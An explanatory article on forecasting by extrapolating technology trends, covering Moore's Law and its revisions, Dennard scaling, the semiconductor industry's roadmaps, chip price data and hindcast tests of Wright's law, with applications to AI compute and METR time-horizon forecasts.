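# Using past technology trends such as Moore's Law to forecast AI progress

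## What it means to extrapolate a technology trend

To extrapolate a technology trend is to fit a curve to past measurements of some quantity and extend it to predict future values. The method suits technologies that improve by a steady percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which Gordon Moore first put at one year and later at about two. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly plot the computing power that goes into AI models, or the difficulty of the tasks that the models complete, and extend the line to estimate when it will reach a level they care about. How reliable that estimate is depends on why past growth was steady and whether the cause will last.

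### From measurements to a line

The forecaster first needs a measure that means the same thing every year. This could be the number of components per chip, which anyone can count, rather than a vague standard like "better chips."

The next step is to plot the measure against time on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. On an ordinary scale, a quantity that keeps doubling looks nearly flat for most of the chart and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to judge by eye whether its growth is speeding up or slowing down.

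The algebra is short. Let y₀ be the starting value and T the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. Then after a time t

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/T.

This is a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, or one divided by the doubling time T. Forecasters usually fit the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data points. To extend the line, they just put a future date into the equation.

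With the doubling time in months, the growth factor over a year is 2^(12/T). Some conversions:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4× | about 1,050,000× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | about 145,000× |
| 12 months | 2× | 1,024× |
| 20 months | 1.5× | 64× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 32× |

The results in the middle column look modest. In the last column, a doubling time of six months instead of seven makes the result about seven times larger.

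### Moore's forecast of 1965

In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who ran the research laboratory of the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) used as its measure the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components to a chip lowers that cost at first, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain number, the cost rises again because fewer of the more complex chips work. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

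Moore's graph had five data points and did not name the devices behind them. EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices*, using work by museum curator David Laws, matched the points to Fairchild products. The 1963 match is inferred from the height of the plotted point, and some of the dates are approximate. The last column below gives values from a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of the five data points.

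| Year | Components | Logarithm to base 2 | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1962 | 7 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 1963 | 18 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| 1964 | 34 | 5.1 | 31.6 |
| 1965 | 58 | 5.9 | 63.1 |

The fitted line doubles almost exactly every 12 months, and every count is within about 14% of it. Moore's own arithmetic was simpler. Six doublings from a single transistor make 64 components and ten more make 65,536, so he forecast 65,000 components for 1975. He plotted this on a base-2 axis, where the increase appeared as a step from 6 to 16. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) remarked that the axis had made it hard for readers to see that he was going from sixty components to sixty thousand.

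If the count doubled every two years instead of every year, 64 components in 1965 would become 2,048 by 1975 rather than 65,536, a difference of a factor of 32. After one year, however, the two forecasts would have been 91 and 128, and an observer could easily have attributed that gap to the choice of chip.

Moore's own data also support a slower rate. A line through the last three points has a doubling time of about 14 months and reaches roughly 20,000 components in 1975, less than a third of his figure. His forecast that the number of components that minimized cost per component would rise from 50 in 1965 to about 1,000 in 1970 implies the same slower pace. This line and Moore's both pass close to the recent data, so the forecaster has to decide how far back the relevant data go.

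An error in the growth rate affects a forecast of when a trend will reach a given level less than it affects a forecast of the level at a given date. For chips to reach 65,000 components takes ten doublings, which last until 1975 if the count doubles every year and until 1985 if it doubles every two years. Using the wrong one of these rates changes the level forecast for 1975 by a factor of 32, but the waiting time by only a factor of two. An error in the starting value or the target level matters even less. If either is wrong by a factor of ten, the date shifts by 3.3 doublings, however far ahead the forecast reaches. That is 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and about six and a half years if it is two years. Measurement errors therefore shift the date less when the trend is fast, while an error in the growth rate shifts it more the further ahead the forecast reaches.

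Moore also checked whether anything he knew of ruled out a chip with 65,000 components, the end point of his forecast. He calculated that a quarter of a million components would fit on a square inch with the tolerances manufacturers already achieved, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers, the discs of silicon from which makers cut chips, were usually an inch or more across. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly all chips work, only a need for engineering effort, and he argued that flat circuits could shed their heat. His forecast was close to the actual result, since he predicted ten doublings in the decade and there were nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*.

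A trend line extrapolated without such a check can be badly wrong. In a 1975 talk, Moore observed that wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips on them and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this extrapolation gave a wafer 57 inches across for 2000. Moore told the story as an example of how ridiculous extrapolated exponentials can be. When he told it, the industry was using 300-millimetre wafers, which are about 12 inches across.

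### Inputs, efficiency and outputs

Moore wanted to predict how many components a chip would hold, and he did so by extending the trend in that number. AI forecasters usually want to predict when machines will be able to do something, such as the work of a software engineer, but none of the trends they extend measures that ability directly. They use three kinds of trends, and each requires a further assumption to produce a date.

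**Inputs** are what developers put into an AI system, chiefly computing power and money. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) used to train a model. In 2022 the research organisation Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the training compute of more than a hundred notable models going back to 1952. It found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. It then projected training compute forward, assuming that growth would slow to the pre-2010 rate at an uncertain date.

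Such a curve gives the compute available in any year, but dating a capability also requires an estimate of how much compute it needs. Epoch AI took its thresholds from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it might take to train AI that transforms society. With no allowance for better algorithms, the median projection passed the lowest threshold in August 2030, the middle one in August 2046 and the highest in May 2072. The compute curve was the same each time, so the nearly 42-year gap came entirely from the choice of threshold, and more data on past compute would not have narrowed it.

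**Efficiency** trends track how much a given input yields. Examples are price-performance, which is the computation that a dollar buys, and the capability that developers get from a unit of computation, which rises as algorithms improve. Moore's trend also belongs here, because he tracked the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make, and he expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years.

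To forecast the size of future AI models from an efficiency trend, forecasters also need a forecast of spending. They then need the same threshold as they would for an input trend. Training compute is dollars multiplied by computation per dollar, so the doublings per year of the two add up. If spending doubles every year and price-performance doubles every two years, compute doubles one and a half times a year, or once every eight months. If spending then levels off, the doubling time of compute rises to 24 months, even though price-performance is still improving at the same rate. A forecaster who had only fitted a line to total compute would not have predicted the slowdown.

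Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long, so Epoch AI did not simply extend its six-month doubling time for training compute into the future. The trend could continue only as long as falling computation costs helped sustain it. Epoch AI's guesses for how much longer it would last ranged from about eight years, if the cost of computation took 12 years to fall tenfold, to about 18 years, if that took four years and specialised chips helped.

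**Outputs** are what AI systems can do, as measured by tests. The most widely used output trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Using Moore's method, they plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

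A forecaster who extrapolates an output trend doesn't need to know how much compute is enough. They still have to choose a level of output (a month-long task is two doublings beyond a week-long one) and assume that success on the test tasks carries over to the work in question. METR's tasks are scored automatically, whereas real work seldom is, and it often involves other people, limited resources and conditions that change midway. When Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for this kind of "messiness", they found that models did worse on the messier ones than their length would predict, but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

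If that pattern holds for real work, the error in a forecast is limited. Suppose a model's horizon on real projects is always a quarter of its horizon on the test. Real projects then lag by a constant two doublings, or 14 months at METR's rate. If the gap widens, the horizon on real projects grows more slowly than the horizon on the test, and adding a fixed delay to METR's trend won't give the right dates for real work.

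In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam relies largely on OpenAI's internal figures, and he believes that the gap between METR's measurements and AI's performance on real work is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents improved quickly but still failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than the horizons METR had measured by early 2026. Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself, on its own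 mix of work. Success on that work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models, so even a single employer does not have one real-world horizon to compare with METR's trend.

### Conditional forecasts and expectations

Extending a trend line gives a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if a named assumption holds. It leaves open how likely the assumption is. For example, Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if the trend they measured continued and carried over to real software work, AI that can complete month-long software tasks would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

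Kwa and colleagues called this an 80% confidence interval. It accounts for which tasks and models happened to be in the sample, how much results varied from run to run, and some choices of method. It leaves out the chance that the trend changes and the chance that the test tasks are misleading, which they say account for most of their uncertainty. Anyone who quotes the interval as an 80% chance that AI will complete month-long tasks by mid-2030 is therefore assuming that the trend will continue and that the test tasks are a reliable guide.

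An expectation is what a forecaster believes will happen, all things considered, including the possibility that the trend breaks. A conditional forecast only states what will happen if the trend continues. If growth stalls, an expectation of continued growth is wrong, while a conditional forecast is untested because its condition failed. Moore's forecast was an expectation, because he wrote that he saw no reason for the rate to change much within ten years, though he didn't put a probability on the trend continuing.

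In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of that year. As she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Two full doublings would make 20 hours, so the trend alone implied somewhat less. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might recently have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By February METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra had raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

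## Moore's Law in the chip industry: its record and the coordination behind it

In 1965 Moore forecast ten years of annual doubling, and in 1975 he told a conference of engineers that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. Growth continued at roughly that pace for decades, which is why forecasters in other fields so often cite Moore's Law as a precedent. The precedent is complicated because people changed both the rate and the quantity that the law describes, and because from the late 1980s chipmakers and their suppliers met to plan the growth they were also predicting.

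### The 1975 revision

Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the complexity of chips had doubled about every year since their introduction and that the cost per function had fallen several thousandfold. He attributed part of the growth in complexity to larger chips, which had room for more components, and part to manufacturers drawing finer lines on the silicon, which made each component smaller. He credited the rest to "cleverness", meaning better design that removed wasted space.

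According to Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Moore credited larger chips with a factor of 20, finer lines with a factor of 32 and cleverness with a factor of about 100. Multiplied together, they give

20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000,

which is roughly the growth from the single transistor of 1959 to the 65,000 components of the most complex chip of 1975. Counted in doublings, larger chips supplied 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.7, or 16 doublings in 16 years.

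Moore expected the gains from cleverness to run out. His newest data point was a memory chip made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which Intel, the company he co-founded, was developing. The active parts of a CCD already sit as close together as they can, so he saw almost no waste left to remove. He rounded cleverness's share up to half of all doublings, subtracted it, and got one doubling every two years. Without the rounding, the other 9.3 doublings in 16 years come to one every 21 months, which would mean more than 50-fold growth over a decade instead of 32-fold.

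Moore split the trend into causes and asked which would last. This was a better method than extending the line, and it gave him roughly the right slope but the wrong date for the change. He assumed that yearly doubling would last another five years because Intel had larger CCD memories on the way. "I knew too much," he later wrote. Engineers then found that stray radiation from a chip's packaging could wipe out the data in a CCD. Intel dropped CCD memories after its first product, and growth slowed at once. Five yearly doublings multiply a count by 32, while five years at the slower rate multiply it by 5.7, so his forecast for 1980 was too high by a factor of more than five.

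### How the law changed, and how well it fitted

In his own review of the record, Moore found that the number of components on a chip had doubled every two years from 1975. Flamm thinks the industry did better. Makers of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers, typically quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, which means it doubled every 18 months. Engineers and journalists came to call this Moore's Law too. By 1996, the 18-month figure was so familiar that *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) attributed it to Moore's 1975 talk, in which he had said two years.

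Part of the disagreement comes from whether people count a chip's capacity or its density. Flamm estimates that the area of a DRAM chip grew about 1.4 times with each generation. If capacity quadruples in a three-year generation while area grows 1.4 times, density rises only 2.9-fold, which means it doubles about every 24 months. An exponential curve fitted directly to the densities of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s gives a similar doubling time of about 26 months. The curve accounts for 76% of the variation among the chips, which is a decent fit but weaker than we would normally expect of a law.

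Intel's *Press Kit* now defines Moore's Law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In 1965 Moore had expected the cost of each component to fall steeply. The main versions differ a good deal over a decade:

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,024× |
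| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months, from about 1980 | 32× |
| Popular version | Capacity of a DRAM chip | 18 months | about 100× |
| Curve through 43 DRAM chips | Transistors per square millimetre | 26 months | about 25× |
| Intel today | Transistors per chip | 24 months | 32× |

Moore's choice of data also made the trend look smoother than it was. His 1975 chart has no chips between 1965 and 1968. In 1979 he explained that it had been difficult to find a product from those years whose complexity came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Since he wanted to chart that limit, leaving out simpler chips was reasonable. But in 1977 his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in *Science* with a label that dropped the restriction to complex circuits, so readers could easily mistake it for an unbroken record of chips in general.

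Moore also had information that outsiders lacked, which helped him in 1965 but misled him in 1975. The last point on his 1965 chart was a device of about 60 components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but had not yet put on sale. The last point in 1975 was Intel's CCD memory.

The number of components on a chip grew exponentially for decades, but the doubling time ranged from one year to a little over two, so the record supports a looser claim than the familiar version of Moore's Law.

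### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

For about three decades smaller transistors were also faster, and they did not make chips run hotter. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, sets out the rules behind this, which the engineer Robert Dennard published in 1974 and which engineers now call Dennard scaling. Suppose a designer divides every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, and divides the voltage by k as well. Then:

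- The current and the capacitance (the charge the circuit must move for each volt) also fall by a factor of k.
- The time the circuit takes to switch falls by a factor of k, so the chip can run k times as fast.
- The power each circuit uses is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of k².
- The area of each circuit also falls by a factor of k², so k² times as many fit on the same piece of silicon.

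The lower power per circuit and the larger number of circuits cancel out, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. With a scaling factor k of about 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area, ran 1.4 times as fast and needed no extra cooling. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose as a result. Intel's 80386 processor started at 16 megahertz in 1985, and the Pentium started at 66 megahertz in 1993.

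The rules stopped working because designers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that runs at a lower voltage also has to switch on at a lower voltage, and then it does not switch off completely. The insulating layer beneath the gate, the electrode that turns the transistor on and off, had also become too thin. In the 90-nanometre generation of 2004, it was only a couple of molecules thick, and Moore described how current leaked straight through it by quantum tunnelling.

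A circuit's switching power is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

If a circuit's dimensions shrink by a factor of k while the voltage stays the same, its capacitance falls by a factor of k, so raising the frequency by k leaves its power unchanged. But k² times as many circuits now fit in the same area, so a k of 1.4 doubles the heat per square millimetre with each generation. Manufacturers avoided this by holding the frequency down and using the extra transistors for other purposes, such as putting several processor cores on one chip. Clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk, and Kyu puts present speeds at a little over 3 gigahertz.

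Processor clock speed doubled roughly every two years, from 66 megahertz in 1993 to about 3 gigahertz in 2004, and the trend gave no warning that it was about to end. Another twenty years at that rate would have produced processors running at about 3,000 gigahertz in 2024. The number of transistors per chip kept rising after 2004, although it and clock speed had risen together for decades because transistors were shrinking.

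### Density and cost since 2011

The cost trend broke next. According to figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, published in Asterisk in 2023, the cost per transistor fell until the 28-nanometre generation of 2011 and rose after it. In the 3-nanometre generation, the most advanced in 2023, a transistor cost about as much as it had around 2005. Density was still growing exponentially on the best chips, for buyers who could afford them. The trend had therefore been over for more than a decade by Moore's original measure, which tied the number of components to the lowest cost, but it continued by Intel's current definition, which counts transistors and allows a small rise in cost.

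New generations were also arriving more slowly. In Kyu's list of microprocessors, the 22-nanometre generation came 25 months after the 32-nanometre generation of March 2010, and the 14-nanometre generation followed about three years later, in 2015. The names of recent generations no longer describe a length on the chip. Features on a chip sold as "3-nanometre" can measure tens of nanometres.

In 2023 Asterisk estimated that manufacturers could keep shrinking transistors for less than another decade. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's current roadmap organisation, expected photolithography, the process that prints circuits with light, to reach its limits around 2029. Stacking transistors in layers can raise density without making them smaller, and Intel was aiming for a tenfold improvement by 2030 with new materials. The price-performance of AI chips is a separate measure, which designers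 can also improve by specialising the circuits.

### From SEMATECH to the international roadmap

Until the 1980s, chip companies followed the trend without any formal agreement. Competition from Japan changed this in the United States. In the second half of the 1970s, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on chip manufacturing, and by 1983 Japanese firms held about three quarters of the world market for DRAM. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that the decline of American chipmakers might endanger national security. The department then agreed to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of a research consortium called SEMATECH. A 1984 law had given registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust rules, and Flamm believes this did a lot to make joint planning among rivals feasible.

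SEMATECH began with planning. From June 1987 to March 1988 its future members held a series of workshops, with about 30 topics that included lithography, etching, packaging and factory automation. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the results from inside the organisation. The lithography group, for example, realised that new exposure tools took so long to develop that members would have to decide quickly if they wanted to print lines of 0.35 micrometres by 1993. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre. The lines on Moore's 1975 chip were five micrometres wide.)

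In April 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government met in North Carolina to consider a more ambitious plan called MicroTech 2000. They asked whether American companies could have a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, roughly one generation earlier than expected, and drew up a timetable for it. People in the industry generally thought the technology could be developed faster but questioned whether doing so would be profitable.

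The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chipmakers, took over the work and put Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people spent three days in Irving, Texas, working on the first national roadmap, a plan for the next 15 years. Eleven working groups had circulated drafts beforehand. At the workshop they alternated between separate and joint sessions until they agreed, because the lithography group could not settle its figures without knowing what the materials and wiring groups planned.

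The group updated it in 1994, assuming that chips would continue to quadruple in complexity every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this. Spencer and Seidel explain that the participants could not agree on any other rate or on how growth would slow, so the coordinating committee kept Moore's Law as the industry's planning assumption.

In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Full revisions followed every two years from 1999. The 2015 edition, which came out in 2016, was the last. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, has a wider scope, and its first report came out in 2017.

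### How a shared timetable worked

A new generation of chips needs many separate inventions at the same time. A company that sells exposure tools for 0.25-micrometre lines has no customers until another company sells a light-sensitive coating that can record such lines. It also depends on the makers of masks, etching machines and inspection equipment. Each supplier has to spend money for years before its first sale. If one is two years late, the others have products that nobody can use yet. A supplier that suspects a delay elsewhere therefore has a reason to wait, and if enough suppliers wait, they cause the delay themselves.

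The roadmap reduced this risk. Its organisers set a date for each feature size by extending the historical trend, and the working groups then determined what every part of the process would have to achieve by that date. Dennard's rules made this possible by turning a feature size many years away into specific requirements for voltage, insulation and so on.

The groups also set cost targets. The 1992 roadmap allowed $4.00 for processing each square centimetre of wafer in 1992, falling to $3.50 in 2007, and gave lithography 35% of the total. A maker of lithography tools knew what its customers would want and roughly when, and could calculate that its part of the process had to cost no more than about $1.40 per square centimetre in 1992 and about $1.20 in 2007.

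Later editions color-coded each requirement by how ready the industry was to meet it. White meant manufacturers already had a solution, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody did. Engineers called the red part of a table the "red brick wall". Companies paid for their own work on the nearest two generations and shared the cost of the next two with the rest of the research community. Universities, government laboratories and consortia led the search for ideas beyond that.

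Kyu traces one such wall through successive editions. A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell, and the 2001 edition called for a cell of 0.0041 square micrometres by 2013, which nobody then knew how to make. Researchers had a solution by 2007, and the 2013 edition listed a cell of 0.0047 square micrometres for 2013, about 15% larger than the target set twelve years earlier. The 2001 edition also set a target of 0.0019 square micrometres for 2016, but the 2017 roadmap projected a cell of that size for 2019. The red brick wall in the 2017 roadmap was only four years away.

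The roadmap could not compel anyone to follow it. It contained no research budgets and did not choose between competing solutions, and Kyu compares it to advice from expert consultants. Producing it cost about $1 million a year, which was tiny compared with SEMATECH's budget. Its influence depended on companies believing that enough others would keep to its dates.

### The 1992 targets and what companies shipped

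If companies had just followed the plan, new generations would have arrived on the planned dates. The table below compares the dates from the MicroTech 2000 workshop and the 1992 roadmap with Kyu's dates for microprocessors. The comparison is approximate because the later roadmaps used DRAM to set the pace, and because the actual feature sizes in the last two rows were 0.13 and 0.09 micrometres.

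| Feature size (micrometres) | MicroTech 2000 plan | 1992 roadmap | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.12 | 2000 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 | none | 2007 | May 2004 |

The roadmap started from 0.5 micrometres in 1992, and its first two targets were accurate. The industry then moved ahead of schedule, and by 2004 it was about three years early. Between the 0.35-micrometre generation and the last row, the roadmap implied that finer lines would double density every three years and four months, but companies did so every two years and four months. From 1999 they were closer to the MicroTech 2000 dates, which many in the industry had thought uneconomic, than to the schedule they had agreed on.

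Moore's explanation is that companies reacted to the forecast. Once they all recognised that a new generation came every three years, each tried to get ahead of its competitors by moving to a two-year interval. SEMATECH had made shorter intervals a goal in 1992, and after the 0.25-micrometre generation came a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had planned, the 1997 edition scheduled the next one after two years as well. The 1999 edition planned a return to three-year intervals, but manufacturers ignored it and introduced the 0.13-micrometre generation in 2001, two years after the previous one.

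### The evidence from chip prices

Flamm used prices to test how much the faster schedule mattered. He calculated the cost of a component as the cost of processing a unit of silicon area, times the area of the chip, divided by the number of components on it. He assumed the processing cost stays constant. If a new generation arrives every three years with four times the components on twice the area, the cost per component halves each generation, a fall of 21% a year.

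Actual prices fell faster than that, by about 30% a year between 1974 and 1995. Flamm traced the difference to chip designs that packed memory cells more tightly, partly by building them in three dimensions. As a result, chip size grew by a factor of only 1.4 per generation, and with that figure the formula also gives a 30% annual decline. Moore had expected this kind of cleverness to run out in the 1970s.

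Shortening the interval from three years to two raises the predicted fall to 41% a year. But prices in the late 1990s fell by more than 60% a year. Flamm's figures, adjusted for quality, are as follows:

| Period | DRAM, yearly fall | Microprocessors, yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 40% | 38% |
| 1985–1994 | 20% | 27% |
| Early 1990s to end of 1995 | 12% (from 1991) | 47% (from 1993) |
| End of 1995 to late 1990s | 64% (to 1998) | 62% (to 1999) |

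On a logarithmic scale, the faster schedule accounts for a little under a third of the change from 30% to 60%. Flamm attributed much of the rest to temporary causes such as swings in demand, stronger competition and shorter product lives, and he predicted that price declines would slow to somewhat over 40% a year. Anyone extrapolating from the late 1990s alone would have mistaken the effects of temporary market conditions for a lasting improvement in technology.

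### Why the trend lasted

Moore came to describe his law as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", in a remark that Schaller quotes. He said everybody in the industry knew the curve and knew that a company that left it would fall behind. Flamm explains how such a belief can sustain itself. A company might earn more by introducing new technology slowly if its competitors were slow too. But if it expects them to keep to the usual schedule, it has to do the same, so the schedule holds. This requires no agreement between companies, which would help explain why new DRAM generations arrived regularly every three years before any roadmap existed.

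However, expectations do not explain the particular pace of progress. Companies beat the schedule in the late 1990s and ignored the planned slowdown after 1999, so they were responding to what they thought their competitors would do rather than to the published dates. Belief in Moore's Law was at least as strong in 1990 as in 1980, yet in Flamm's data DRAM prices fell half as fast between 1985 and 1994 as in the ten years before. Expectations also did not keep clock speeds rising once the heat became unmanageable.

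The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore deliberately designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and outcompeting other firms, first at Fairchild and then at Intel. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps to steer Intel's suppliers. In Lécuyer's view, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

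That fits Moore's position at the head of the committee behind the 1992 roadmap, and it explains why a market leader would want to publish a plan its competitors could read. It explains the industry's overall pace less well. DRAM prices fell as steeply as microprocessor prices in the late 1990s, even though Japanese and Korean companies were major producers of memory. Intel may have influenced them indirectly through shared suppliers, but that influence cannot be separated from others using Flamm's price data.

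Competition matches the timing of the price declines better. Prices fell quickly while Japanese companies were entering the market, and again when Korean and Taiwanese companies were expanding. The 64-kilobit generation of DRAM, around 1980, shows how competition could keep the trend going. Most American companies attempted ambitious new designs and ran late. Japanese companies scaled up their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. With only American producers, the whole generation would probably have been delayed.

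Still, competition probably does not deserve all the credit. The Japanese companies had just come out of a joint research programme, which Flamm suspects had lowered their manufacturing costs. In the United States, coordination did not bring quick results, since the years of slow price declines included the first years of SEMATECH, when the consortium kept changing direction. The annual decline in microprocessor prices had already reached 47% before the interval between generations shortened. Flamm doubts that anyone can determine how much the roadmap contributed. Planning may have removed bottlenecks, or suppliers may have hurried simply because a large group of buyers announced earlier dates.

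Physics made this progress possible but did not set its pace. Shrinking features by 30% halves a component's area, whether engineers take two years to do it or five. Flamm even says that Moore's Law was not inevitable and that there was no physical reason for it. This is right about the pace but understates how much the industry owed to Dennard scaling, which improved each generation in several ways at once and let planners calculate their needs 15 years ahead. One of those improvements, the increase in clock speeds, slowed sharply when Dennard scaling broke down.

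The strongest evidence that Moore's Law depended on more than physics is the growing research effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, estimates that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings in the number of researchers, or roughly one per decade. Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate because companies kept adding people as the problem became harder.

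This finding is compatible with both expectations and competition, since a company that must meet a date, or beat a rival to it, will hire whoever it needs. It also limits how much coordination can have achieved. The roadmap was meant partly to save effort by preventing duplicate research, but the number of researchers needed still rose. It might have risen faster without the roadmap.

Rising sales paid for the effort. Industry revenue grew about a hundredfold between Intel's founding in 1968 and the mid-2000s, by Moore's account. But the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, according to Kyu. Moore had already noticed in 2006 that capital costs were growing faster than revenue. Many companies could no longer afford to keep up, and some stopped manufacturing and outsourced it to specialists such as the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.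 A few very large firms ended up with the most advanced production, so each had fewer competitors it could fall behind.

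## Tests of trend forecasts on more than fifty technologies

Moore's Law is famous partly because it lasted, so its record is a poor guide to how trend forecasts usually turn out. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford have applied the same simple method to dozens of other technologies, from polystyrene to milk. They tested it by hindcasting, which means picking a past year, making a forecast from the data available then, and comparing it with what happened.

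### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled yearly data on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They included every series they could find that used the same unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. The longest series covered 39 years.

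They tested six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's Law, under which cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−at).

Here a is the yearly rate of decline on a logarithmic scale, so 0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year.

Another was Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

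cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w).

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, cost falls by about 20% per doubling, as early studies tended to find. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. The other formulas used annual production, to represent economies of scale, or combined and adjusted these ideas.

Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the data before a given year and forecast the cost in every later year of the series. They then repeated this from the next starting year. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual cost, so predicting twice the true cost and predicting half of it count as equally large errors.

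Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's Law was nearly as accurate. The formula based on annual production did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as current scale. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. In series this short, an extra term can easily fit noise.

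Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The most predictable technologies included beer, sodium and aluminium.

Errors were also larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009 and the Moore formula, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of two for 2020 to a factor of about five for 2030.

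### Why Wright's law and Moore's Law forecast alike

It may seem odd that these two laws do almost equally well. Moore's Law depends only on the calendar, while under Wright's law costs would stop falling if production stopped. The technology scholar D. Sahal explained the resemblance in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that after t years it is e^(rt) times its starting value. Putting that into Wright's law gives

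cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−wrt),

which is Moore's Law with a yearly rate of decline a equal to w × r.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked on 51 technologies whether the growth rate of cumulative production, multiplied by the experience exponent w, matches the rate at which prices fall. For solar panels, production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, doubling about every 26 months, and w was 0.380. Multiplying the two gives a yearly logarithmic decline of 0.121, the same as in the price data. A forecaster could therefore say either that solar panels get 23% cheaper with every doubling of production or that they get 11% cheaper every year.

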